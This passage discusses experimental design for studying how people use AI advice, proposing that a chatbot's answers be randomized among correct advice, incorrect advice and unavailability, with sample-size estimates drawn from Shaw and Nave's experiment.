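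Studies that assign advice, rather than letting participants choose when to ask for it, measure how everyone responds, including people who would never have asked. This is more useful for understanding AI summaries that appear above search results whether or not people want them than for understanding a chatbot that people have to open.

For a chatbot, the best option is probably to randomize the response after someone asks for help. The software could return right advice, wrong advice or a message that the assistant is unavailable. Unanswered requests would show how well people do alone on the puzzles they ask about, without assuming that an assistant has no effect when people don't open it.

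People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment asked for help roughly 900 times, so three equal groups would have had about 300 requests each. That is enough to estimate accuracy without advice to within about six percentage points, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise because the same people asked several times. The main drawback is that people who keep finding the assistant unavailable may stop asking. Researchers could limit this by leaving only a few requests unanswered, but they would then need more participants.
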